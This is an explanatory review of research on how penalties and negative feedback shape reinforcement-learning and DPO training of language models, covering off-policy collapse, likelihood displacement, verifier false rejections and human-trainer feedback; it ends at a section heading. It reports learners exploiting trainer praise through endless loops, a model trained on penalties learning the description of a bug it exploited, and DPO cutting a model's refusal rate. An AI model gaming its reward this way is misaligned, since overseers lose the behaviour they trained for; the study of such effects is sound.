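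Since the average updates should match, the difference must come from ways real training departs from the ideal. One departure is that the model took several steps on each batch of attempts. Repeated steps on a few successes pull the policy towards copying them and away from right solutions it didn't sample, while repeated steps on a few failures push it away from those failures and leave the unsampled solutions available. *EntroPIC* (2025) states a mathematical result that training on successes lowers entropy and training on failures raises it. That result must also depend on something besides fresh attempts and exact averages, because with only those, both kinds of training change entropy by the same amount.

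Zhu and colleagues also tried multiplying the reward for successes by 0.1 while keeping penalties at full strength. This weighted version matched PPO's accuracy on MATH and kept pass@256 close to that of the untrained model. It also avoided the noticeable drop in performance that penalties alone caused after hundreds of steps.

### Tests on other models and tasks

The effect on entropy has held up better than the effect on accuracy. *EAPO* (2026) repeated the comparison on open-ended questions with Qwen3-8B. Training on successes again cut entropy and shortened the answers, while training on failures kept entropy higher and made the answers longer.

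Training on successes alone can also work poorly for small models. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters trained this way collapsed within 20 steps, and its answers became very short. On an arithmetic puzzle, models trained only on successes stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only a final answer.

Tang and colleagues found that failures alone were often inadequate too. They compared training on successes, on failures and on both with three models:

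- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either kind alone, but less than with both. Training on failures merely matched ordinary training at pass@32.
- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions got worse with either kind alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers when trained on successes. When trained on failures it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters.

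Repeated penalties would produce this kind of garbled text if they kept moving probability away from likely tokens and nothing moved it back towards right answers. Tang and colleagues also took four times as many steps on each batch as Zhu's group, so more of their penalties applied to attempts from an outdated policy, which may also have contributed.

They did confirm that weighting penalties more heavily than rewards helps. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best validation results came from giving successes half the weight of failures. The weighted method from Zhu's group also beat DAPO, a GRPO variant, by about one point on average for each of the three models. A method that strengthened penalties only on likely tokens and rewards only on unlikely ones beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points, though Tang and colleagues had to fade out the extra weight during training to prevent a collapse.

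Penalties also seem to have a different effect when rewards accompany them. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected answers from a fully trained model, then calculated at each earlier checkpoint whether the penalties were making those answers more or less likely. When they trained with penalties alone, to make a model forget chosen text, the penalties consistently made the final answers more likely. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties made the final answers less likely, while the rewards made them more likely.

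A policy's initial probabilities explain how one penalty changes it, and perhaps where a long series of penalties alone will lead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, penalties act more to slow the changes that rewards cause, which may keep alternatives available for longer. Wang and colleagues got higher scores on every task they tried by varying the strength of the penalties during training.

### Failures from an older policy

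Generating attempts is slow, so developers often reuse old ones or let one set of machines write attempts while another trains the model. The policy then receives penalties for answers it would no longer give. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why this can destroy a model. If an older policy μ wrote the attempts and the rewards are +1 and −1, the plain update tries to maximise

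$$\sum_{\text{right } y}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{\text{wrong } y}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The first sum has a maximum, which the policy reaches by copying the right answers in the old data. The second sum has no maximum because −log π(y) grows without limit as the probability of a wrong answer y approaches zero. The learner can therefore always improve its score by making a wrong answer rarer, even when its probability is already negligible.

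In the policy with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, a first penalty on the least likely answer cut its probability to 0.0016. A learner that samples fresh answers from the policy would now need about 600 tries, on average, to draw that answer again. This limits repeated penalties, but it also makes it hard to recover a right answer that a verifier penalised by mistake. A learner with a stored copy of the answer can penalise it again at once. A second penalty cuts its probability to 0.0002 and raises the most likely answer's to 0.982.

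Le Roux and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 16 stored attempts per question. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions didn't state an answer in the required form. PPO avoided the collapse but soon stopped improving, because it ignores attempts whose probability has already changed by more than a set proportion.

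Their remedy is to multiply the update for each failure by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right)$$

After the two penalties in the example, this factor is about 0.02, so a third penalty would have one-fiftieth of its usual strength. Successes keep their full weight. Le Roux and colleagues proved that the quantity being maximised then has an upper limit, but only if the factor can fall to zero. The model kept improving throughout the test. Training was also stable when failures were discarded, but accuracy was substantially lower.

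With the multiplier in place, failures could safely make up most of the signal. Accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH was highest when successes had 10% to 20% of the total weight. In a further test on GSM8K, the researchers kept one right answer for each problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when attempts were chosen at random. This selection method worked less well early in training on MATH, where right answers were scarce.

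When a policy trains on old attempts, the baseline also affects more than the variance of the update. A lower baseline pulls the policy towards the data, and a higher one pushes it away. Suppose two of five attempts are right, so that the usual baseline is 0.4 and the advantages are +0.6 for right attempts and −0.4 for wrong ones. Lowering the baseline to 0.3 changes them to +0.7 and −0.3. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a method that deliberately lowers the baseline, and shows that this is equivalent to adding some ordinary supervised training on the old attempts. The change keeps the policy close to answers for which it has data, but the policy learns less from failures. A baseline low enough to guarantee stability would remove the penalties for failures altogether.

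A related problem arises when a training system does not record how likely each answer was under the policy that wrote it. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the advantages in a group sum to zero, but the loss multiplies each one by the answer's current negative log-probability. Suppose a right and a wrong answer have advantages of +1 and −1, and both have probability 0.1. Their contributions to the loss are equal in size, at 2.3. If the policy has since changed so that the right answer has probability 0.3 and the wrong one 0.01, the sizes are 1.2 and 4.6. The wrong answer now dominates the loss, and training can become unstable.

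### Right answers that share text with wrong ones

A wrong attempt may contain many correct steps, and a penalty on the whole attempt makes those steps less likely too. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma et al., 2026) used ordinary supervised training to make models imitate solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and showed how much useful material such solutions can contain.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 53.5 on mathematics tests whether it had been trained to imitate wrong or right solutions to mathematics problems. On tests of general reasoning, it scored 66.2 after imitating wrong solutions and 51.4 after imitating right ones. In the reverse experiment, where the training questions came from a general knowledge test, wrong solutions helped the same model more in mathematics than right ones did, but this advantage vanished for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.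 Di and colleagues also tried this kind of imitation on models already trained with reinforcement learning, and it did not improve the average score of all three.

GRPO partly protects the correct steps in a failed attempt. If one of five attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5, so the advantages applied to a step that appears in all five sum to zero. But if the successful attempt took a different route, a correct step shared by the four failures receives only penalties.

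The problem is more serious in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the pair-based method that Di and colleagues used with plausible mistakes. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π_ref is the model before training, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the preferred answer falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the rejected one falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss improves even though the preferred answer has become half as likely.

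Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it using one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised "No" and "Never". The damage depends on which tokens gain probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to harmless variants such as "yes".

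The cause is how the model represents tokens. It calculates each logit by multiplying a vector for the context, called the hidden state, by a vector for the token. A DPO update moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. For simplicity, suppose each token's vector is a single number, −1 for "Yes", +1 for "No" and +2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by 1 − 2 = −1. The logits then change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only the logit for "Yes" rises.

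For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected answers. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety test dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding supervised training on the preferred answers.

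This complicates the advice to train on plausible mistakes. A rejected answer that closely resembles the right one carries more information about the model's error, but penalizing it is also more likely to lower the probability of the right answer. Di and colleagues obtained gains from plausible mistakes, so the problem is avoidable, at least for some models and tasks.

DPO is also vulnerable to squeezing because it often trains on stored pairs whose rejected answers the model would hardly ever give. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple softmax classifier, which shows that it isn't specific to language models. It counters the effect by shrinking the penalty when the rejected answer is already very unlikely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to directions in which the loss curves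 steeply, where penalties make errors grow fastest. Its training method discourages movement in those directions.

Dropping the penalties altogether is a poor solution. Wang and colleagues removed them from early DPO training, when the penalties were pushing against the model's final answers, and the resulting model won fewer comparisons.

### Text seen only as penalised examples

A model has to store something about a particular text to make that text less likely. An experiment with Pythia-160M, a small open language model, tested whether the model could later use this information. The texts were passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26.

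The model first learned to write a set of random passwords. DPO then trained it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 others, which appeared in this stage only as rejected examples. In the last stage, the model learned to write 95% of the rejected passwords whenever the prompt began with a special prefix. The remaining 5% were never training targets.

With the special prefix, the model nevertheless gave the tokens of those remaining passwords about 13% more probability than chance, or 4.3% instead of 3.8% for a typical token. Random passwords scored the same way stayed slightly below chance. The effect was consistent across eight runs. It was far too small for the model to recite a password, because 13% more per token makes a whole password only about seven times as likely as chance, which is one in 26¹⁶.

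The conditions were also rather artificial. The effect appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when the held-back passwords made up less than a quarter of the rejected ones. It also required using the prefixes and freezing the first half of the network. The result is best read as proof that such leakage is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens.

A model can still retain text that a penalty has made unlikely. Someone who can see the model's probabilities could look for suspiciously unlikely tokens and work out what it learned to avoid. For example, if developers penalise a model for exploiting a bug in their software, the penalised examples may teach it a description of the bug. Removing sensitive details from those examples is safer than relying on the penalty to suppress them.

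## Why mistaken penalties can go uncorrected

Mistaken penalties tend to last longer than mistaken rewards because a reinforcement learner's choices determine what it observes next. The learner avoids an action that bad luck has made look worse than it is, so it gets no new results that could raise its estimate of the action's value. If luck makes an action look better than it is, the learner tries it again, and further results bring the estimate down.

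Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0.5, while a better one gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A learner tries each once and then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far. One time in five, the better option gives 0 on its first try. The learner then chooses the safe option forever and receives 0.3 less reward per attempt, on average, than the better option would give. The safe option always gives the reward the learner expects, and the learner never tries the better option again, so it gets no evidence that its estimate of the better option is too low.

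Another 5% of learners abandon the better option after a good first result, assuming they stay with it when the averages tie. For example, if its first three rewards are 1, 0 and 0, its average drops to 0.33 and the learner switches to the safe option. In total, a quarter of learners end up with the safe option for good.

The opposite mistake loses much less reward. Suppose the uncertain option gives a reward of 1 only 30% of the time, so the safe option is better. A learner that gets lucky on the first try will try the uncertain option about five more times before the option's average reward falls below 0.5. The learner loses about 1 point in total, and every such learner eventually returns to the safe option.

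### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that learning by repeating successes creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options. An observer might attribute the resulting behaviour to a dislike of risk or change, although the learner does not dislike either.

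A penalty makes a language model less likely to give an answer but doesn't rule it out. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when a learner samples an unpromising option less often instead of dropping it. In his example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative.

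If the first two samples average +1, the ten new ones lower the expected overall average to 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new sample raises it only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners finish below zero. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more, and it fades as samples accumulate. A learner that took more samples after a bad start would have the opposite bias.

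Bayesian updating does not fully solve the problem. Denrell also considered learners that start with correct beliefs about how good such options usually are and update them by the rules of probability. Their beliefs are right on average, but when they sample promising options more, most of them end up with a belief below the average value of such options, while a minority overestimate by a larger amount.

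### Averages from adaptively collected data

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general result for learners choosing among any number of options. For every option, the expected average of the observed payoffs is no higher than the true mean. The two are equal only if the number of times the learner picks the option doesn't depend on that option's own results. The theorem has two conditions:

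- **Exploit:** if the learner would pick an option after a given set of results, it would also pick it after the same number of results with a higher average, all else being equal.
- **Independence of irrelevant options:** when the learner doesn't pick an option, that option's results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

With only two options, the Exploit condition is enough. Nie and colleagues give a small example in which each option pays 1 or 0. The learner tries both once, then gives a third try to whichever did better, with ties going to the first option. The bias in the first option's average is

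$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two options' chances of paying 1. If both chances are 0.5, the first option's average is 0.4375 in expectation, and so is the second's. The bias is far larger in the example with the safe option, because an unlucky learner never returns. Over many long runs, the final average for the better option would be about 0.62 instead of 0.8.

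A learner can underrate every option and still rank the best one first, so a biased average doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias in the best option's average quickly disappeared under an algorithm that deliberately explores. It persisted under a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the highest average and can get stuck on a worse one.

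### Exploration and what it costs

One remedy is optimism, which means rating uncertain options higher than the evidence so far supports. Suppose the safe option is known to give an average reward of 0.5, and the learner starts the uncertain option's record with two imaginary successes. After one real failure, the uncertain option's average is still 0.67, so the learner tries it again. If that option succeeds 80% of the time, optimism cuts the chance of abandoning it for good from 25% to 1.6%. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, the learner needs an average of 7.5 tries to reject it instead of 2.5, and loses an extra point of reward.

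Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms use a form of optimism that doesn't run out. A standard version picks the option with the highest value of

$$\text{average payoff} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where t is the total number of attempts so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that option. The second term grows slowly while the learner ignores an option. In the original example, a learner whose first try of the better option failed would choose the safe option twice more and then try the better one again. The cost is that the learner also keeps returning to options that really are bad, though less and less often. The averages remain biased, too. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* simulated UCB on three options with the number of attempts fixed at 200, and the 2019 paper found that all three averages were too low.

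Forced exploration is simpler. If the learner picks at random one time in ten, it will retry an abandoned option about once every 20 attempts. But after it has found the better option, it will still choose the safe one once every 20 attempts, losing 0.015 points per attempt on average. Designers often reduce the rate of random choices over time to limit this loss.

Random restarts involve running the same algorithm several times with different random seeds. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) argues that policy-gradient methods that commit quickly to one action must sometimes miss the best one, even in single-step problems. If so, researchers who use such methods have to try several seeds. If each run has a 25% chance of failing, the chance that five independent runs all fail is 0.1%. Five runs require five times as much training, and researchers also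 need a reliable way to tell which run did best.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also weakens the hot stove effect, but the learner then takes longer to abandon options that are bad in the long run.

All of these repairs depend on the rejected option being rewarded when the learner tries it again, so they correct only penalties that were due to chance. A verifier that consistently rejects a correct answer will reject it on every retry and in every restart.

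### Right answers that a verifier rejects

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often this happens in mathematics. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of about 250,000 problems four times and scored the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two larger language models then reviewed the rejections, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that the models had misjudged one. Most of the false rejections came from differences in wording, formatting or notation.

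The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right. The model wrote about a million answers, so if nearly all the accepted ones were right, the verifier rejected roughly one right answer in ten.

False rejections were more common during training on hard problems. Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with GRPO, using groups of eight attempts per problem. About 20% of all attempts were correct answers that the verifier rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer in 50% of groups, while the language-model reviewers found none in 35%. So in about 15% of groups, the model had solved the problem, but GRPO had no difference in rewards to learn from.

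In other groups, the model received penalties for right answers. Suppose three of eight attempts are right but the verifier accepts only one of them. The accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the two rejected right answers get −0.38 each, the same as the wrong ones. With correct verdicts, each of the three would get +1.29.

The proposed fix, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that rechecks answers that Prime Verifier rejects. It added only 6% to the cost of training. The table shows accuracy after training with and without it.

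| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, without / with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without / with TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 / 68.7 | 62.7 / 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 / 73.4 | 79.8 / 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 / 43.4 | 48.2 / 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 / 32.4 | 38.0 / 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 / 54.5 | 57.2 / 60.0 |

Most of the improvement came on HardVerify-Math, 250 problems that Xu and colleagues selected because the answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The training set also consisted of problems on which the verifier had made false rejections, so the gain from a typical training set would probably be smaller. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes another verifier that was far more accurate than the rule-based program it replaced but raised the trained model's score by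 only 0.8 points.

### Why false rejections can still be the cheaper error

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found in *Rate or Fate?* that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same Youden's J. A model reached 16.0% accuracy on programming problems when the verifier rejected 70% of correct attempts, but 14.6% when it accepted 70% of incorrect ones. This may seem to conflict with the hot stove effect, in which a single false rejection can make a learner abandon its best option.

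The two findings are compatible because a language model, unlike a greedy learner, samples answers from its policy, so an answer with a reasonable probability will come up again after a rejection. If the learner answers 102 to 17 × 6 with probability 0.4, and a verifier randomly rejects 70% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.12. With that as the baseline, a rejected 102 lowers the preference for 102 by 0.07, while an accepted one raises it by 0.53. Rejections are more than twice as common, but acceptances have about seven times the effect, so the preference for 102 still rises on average.

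Protection against mistaken penalties weakens as the policy becomes more certain of a wrong answer. A learner that almost never produces the right answer behaves much like a greedy learner. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, the probability of a right answer never recovers if it is exactly zero.

Some sampling settings reduce the probability of certain answers to zero. Top-p sampling at 0.95 draws each token only from the most likely ones that together hold about 95% of the probability, so the model can't produce an answer that needs a rarer token. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared this setting with unrestricted sampling on short programming problems. With top-p sampling, the best score fell from 0.905 to 0.817 for one model and from 0.900 to 0.829 for another. They suggest reduced diversity as one possible cause. They added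 no deliberate errors to the verifier in this comparison, so it doesn't directly test whether broad sampling helps a model recover from false rejections.

Broad sampling also works best when rejections are random, as they were in the experiment by Rad and colleagues. Prime Verifier's rejections often depended on how the model wrote its answer, so it would reject the same wording again. The model can recover if it sometimes writes the answer in a form the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that learning stalls when false rejections cover an entire domain, and resampling then cannot substitute for a better verifier.

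However, a second verifier can add false positives, which are the more harmful error. TinyV reviews only rejections, so it can't remove the first verifier's false positives but can add new ones, and Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported. If the first verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a second verifier that rescues every right answer will lower Youden's J if it accepts more than 10% of the wrong ones.

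## What disapproval and silence from human trainers mean

A person training a learner may praise an action one day and scold the learner for it the next because the learner has improved, even though the goal has not changed. A rule-based verifier, by contrast, gives a particular answer the same verdict every time.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, demonstrated this with a virtual dog. They asked people to teach the dog to reach a yellow tile by the shortest route that avoided a patch of green tiles. After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog actually followed a script. In its first two runs, depending on the group, it walked straight through the green tiles, took a detour around them or took the shortest allowed route. In the third run,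 every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that run.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green tiles | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest allowed route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step and the goal were the same in all three groups, so no fixed reward for that step could explain both the praise and the scolding. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two, but those two did not differ significantly from each other.

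Feedback can also refer to something other than the last action. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement learning with human teachers*, found that untrained people teaching a simulated robot used rewards partly to guide what it did next. These teachers also gave more positive feedback than negative. Metz and colleagues add that feedback depends on factors such as how much the person giving it knows and how tired they are.

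### Three interpretations of feedback

Algorithms that learn from human trainers need some assumption about what the feedback means. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), treats feedback as a value to predict. It estimates the feedback ĥ(s, a) that the trainer would give for action a in state s, then adjusts the estimate in proportion to the error, H − ĥ(s, a), when the actual feedback H arrives. It picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, without counting any feedback that might come later. This makes sense if the trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects.

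Policy shaping treats feedback as a label marking the action right or wrong, regardless of how strong the praise is, and allows for trainer mistakes. If a trainer mislabels one action in ten at random, each praise multiplies by 9 the odds that the action is right, and each scolding divides them by 9. If the odds start even, two praises and one scolding leave a 90% chance that the action is right.

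MacGlashan and colleagues proposed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that treats feedback as a comment on the learner's current policy. It uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage in the usual policy-gradient update.

Suppose that walking through the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 0.6 and the shortest allowed route 1. The detour then has an advantage of +0.6 for a dog that always walks through the green tiles and −0.4 for a dog that always takes the shortest route, which matches the change of sign in the experiment. But the advantage is 0 for a dog that already takes the detour, and participants gave that dog the most negative feedback on average. They seem to have compared the step with the goal as well as with the dog's earlier behaviour, so the advantage is only an approximate model of what people do.

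MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version that also applies feedback to earlier actions. The proof works because later advantages average zero under the current policy, so crediting them to an earlier action adds no bias.

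A trainer can't see the learner's policy and has to estimate it from behaviour. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to judge a scripted dog as it improved over eight simulated days. Their ratings of its ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average, but their ratings of its daily improvement correlated with the true changes at only 0.44. People may know roughly how good a learner is while misjudging whether it is getting better.

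The choice of interpretation matters when a trainer gives less praise over time. Suppose a robot predicts feedback of 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, and the trainer now gives +1 for staying still. TAMER lowers its prediction for staying still towards 1, and once the prediction falls below 3, the robot moves forward even though the trainer praised it for staying still. With COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

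MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure consistently on a small wheeled robot. They also tried to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball. COACH learned each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used teaching strategies that suit COACH. The comparison shows that TAMER can fail this way, but not how often it would with ordinary trainers.

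### Praise that leads to endless loops

Standard reinforcement learning would treat the feedback as an ordinary reward and maximise the total. Suppose a dog must take three steps along a path to enter a house, and the trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. Going straight to the house earns 3 points and ends the episode. If the dog first steps back and forth 100 times, it earns 53. Without a time limit, it can always earn more by repeating these steps before going in.

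A learner that cares less about the future may still finish. With a discount factor γ, a dog on the last tile before the house gets 1 for going in at once. Stepping back and forth forever is worth

$$\frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The loop is worth more when γ is above about 0.82. TAMER, which effectively sets γ to 0, would go in.

Knox and Stone named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and traced it to people's tendency to give more praise than punishment. Short-sighted learning avoids the loops, but in experiments reviewed by Poole and Lee (2021) in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, far-sighted learners coped better when the layout of a grid changed. The far-sighted learners also exploited the trainer's praise. One solution was to treat the task as continuing after the learner reached the goal, so that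 finishing no longer cut off future reward.

A trainer could also remove the loop by punishing each step back as heavily as they praise each step forward, or by praising only arrival at the house. Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this. In their task, a virtual dog had to follow a path around a garden to a house on a grid of nine tiles. Participants saw all 24 possible moves in random order, each made by a different dog, and chose a response to each on a scale from a shock to treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of scolding and praise to no feedback.

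By their own account of what dogs prefer, 36 of 39 participants created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. In the largest loop, the dog left the path and returned through the garden, receiving an average of +1.20 on a scale where the strongest single reward was 1. About two-fifths of participants praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another two-fifths praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn praise just by walking back and forth.

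People might mean "Good dog!" as a message but a biscuit as an incentive. To test this, Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could give only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half could give only spoken feedback. The results were almost the same, as 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the spoken group produced loops.

People gave less net praise for loops once the dog had learned the task, but they kept praising it. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported that 24 of 37 people gave net praise for the large loop after two days of perfect behaviour. In a later experiment with 41 people and seven perfect days, average net praise for the same loop was no longer distinguishable from zero. The participants still praised correct steps, though less than before.

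The clearest evidence comes from three experiments in which 180 people each trained an algorithm that learned from their feedback in real time. Four of the six algorithms maximised total feedback, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about which actions were right. People taught those two the whole task, which was to stay on a path and enter a house. Learners that maximised feedback generally learned to stay on the path, but many never learned to enter the house. In one experiment the learners appeared as preschool children instead of dogs, and the algorithms that treated feedback as evidence again did better.

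Ho and colleagues found no sign that people reduced their praise for the early steps when a learner exploited it. A simulated trainer that rewarded only reaching the goal and punished wrong moves taught all six algorithms, so the reward maximisers were able to learn the task. The human trainers seem to have kept using praise to show which steps were right, even when this kept the learner from finishing.

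### What silence says about an action

A trainer often gives no feedback. TAMER normally skips these cases, policy shaping treats them as uninformative about the right action, and COACH leaves the policy unchanged. But silence can carry information if a trainer is more likely to respond to right actions than to wrong ones, or the reverse.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. They stay silent with probability μ₊ if they think the action was right and μ₋ if they think it was wrong. The chances of silence are then

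$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions, praises 90% of those they think are right and scolds only 10% of those they think are wrong. Silence follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the learner initially gives an action a 50% chance of being right, Bayes' rule gives

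$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.14}{0.5 \times 0.14 + 0.5 \times 0.86} = 0.14$$

| Trainer's habit | Silent when they think it right | Silent when they think it wrong | Chance it is right after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| Mostly corrects | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Does both | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Counting silence as a response, each response from the trainer who mostly praises carries an average of 0.56 bits of information about whether the action was right. A learner that ignores silence gets only 0.36 bits. A learner that mistakes this trainer for one who mostly corrects does even worse, because it treats silence as approval.

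For a trainer with known habits, the most likely right action in a given situation is the one with the highest score:

$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,(n_+ - n_-) + \ln\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})}\,n_0$$

Here n₊, n₋ and n₀ count the times the trainer praised the action, scolded it or stayed silent. For the trainer who mostly praises, each praise adds 2.94 to the score and each silence subtracts 1.82, so two silences outweigh one praise.

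The learner usually has to infer the trainer's habit from the feedback. If clear feedback has shown that the dog should run left when a rat comes from the left, the learner can count how often the trainer praised that move and how often they scolded other moves. It can then use these counts to estimate the habit and apply the estimate where the trainer has said little. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, I-SABL, does this by averaging over possible habits while it searches for the most likely policy.

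*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) compares I-SABL with SABL, a simpler version that assumed the trainer praised and scolded equally often and so ignored silence. Volunteers taught a virtual dog to chase rats that appeared at 12 points around the screen, and 26 of the 43 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned the correct response to every rat in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, and needed fewer steps to do so.

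An earlier comparison shows a separate benefit from treating feedback as labels. SABL, which ignored silence, learned every response in 53% of sessions. An algorithm that also ignored silence but averaged feedback as numbers did so in 17%, and one that counted each silence as a reward of zero did so in 19%. The study had 126 participants, of whom 71 finished training at least one dog.

The benefit of interpreting silence depends on who the trainers are. In the two volunteer studies, which recruited partly from dog-training groups, trainers mostly used praise in 125 of 227 sessions and mostly used correction in only 6. Paid online workers used both in 86% of 519 sessions. I-SABL could benefit most with the volunteers, because silence from someone who both praises and corrects usually carries little information.

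A trainer's habits may also change as the learner improves. Someone who praises a new skill may stop once the learner has mastered it, and silence then means "carry on". A learner that still expects praise for every right action would take the silence as evidence that the action was wrong. Loftin and colleagues' model assumes fixed habits. In 85% of sessions in their first volunteer study, the trainer kept the same habit from the first half to the second, but most praise could still have faded over much longer training.

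### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

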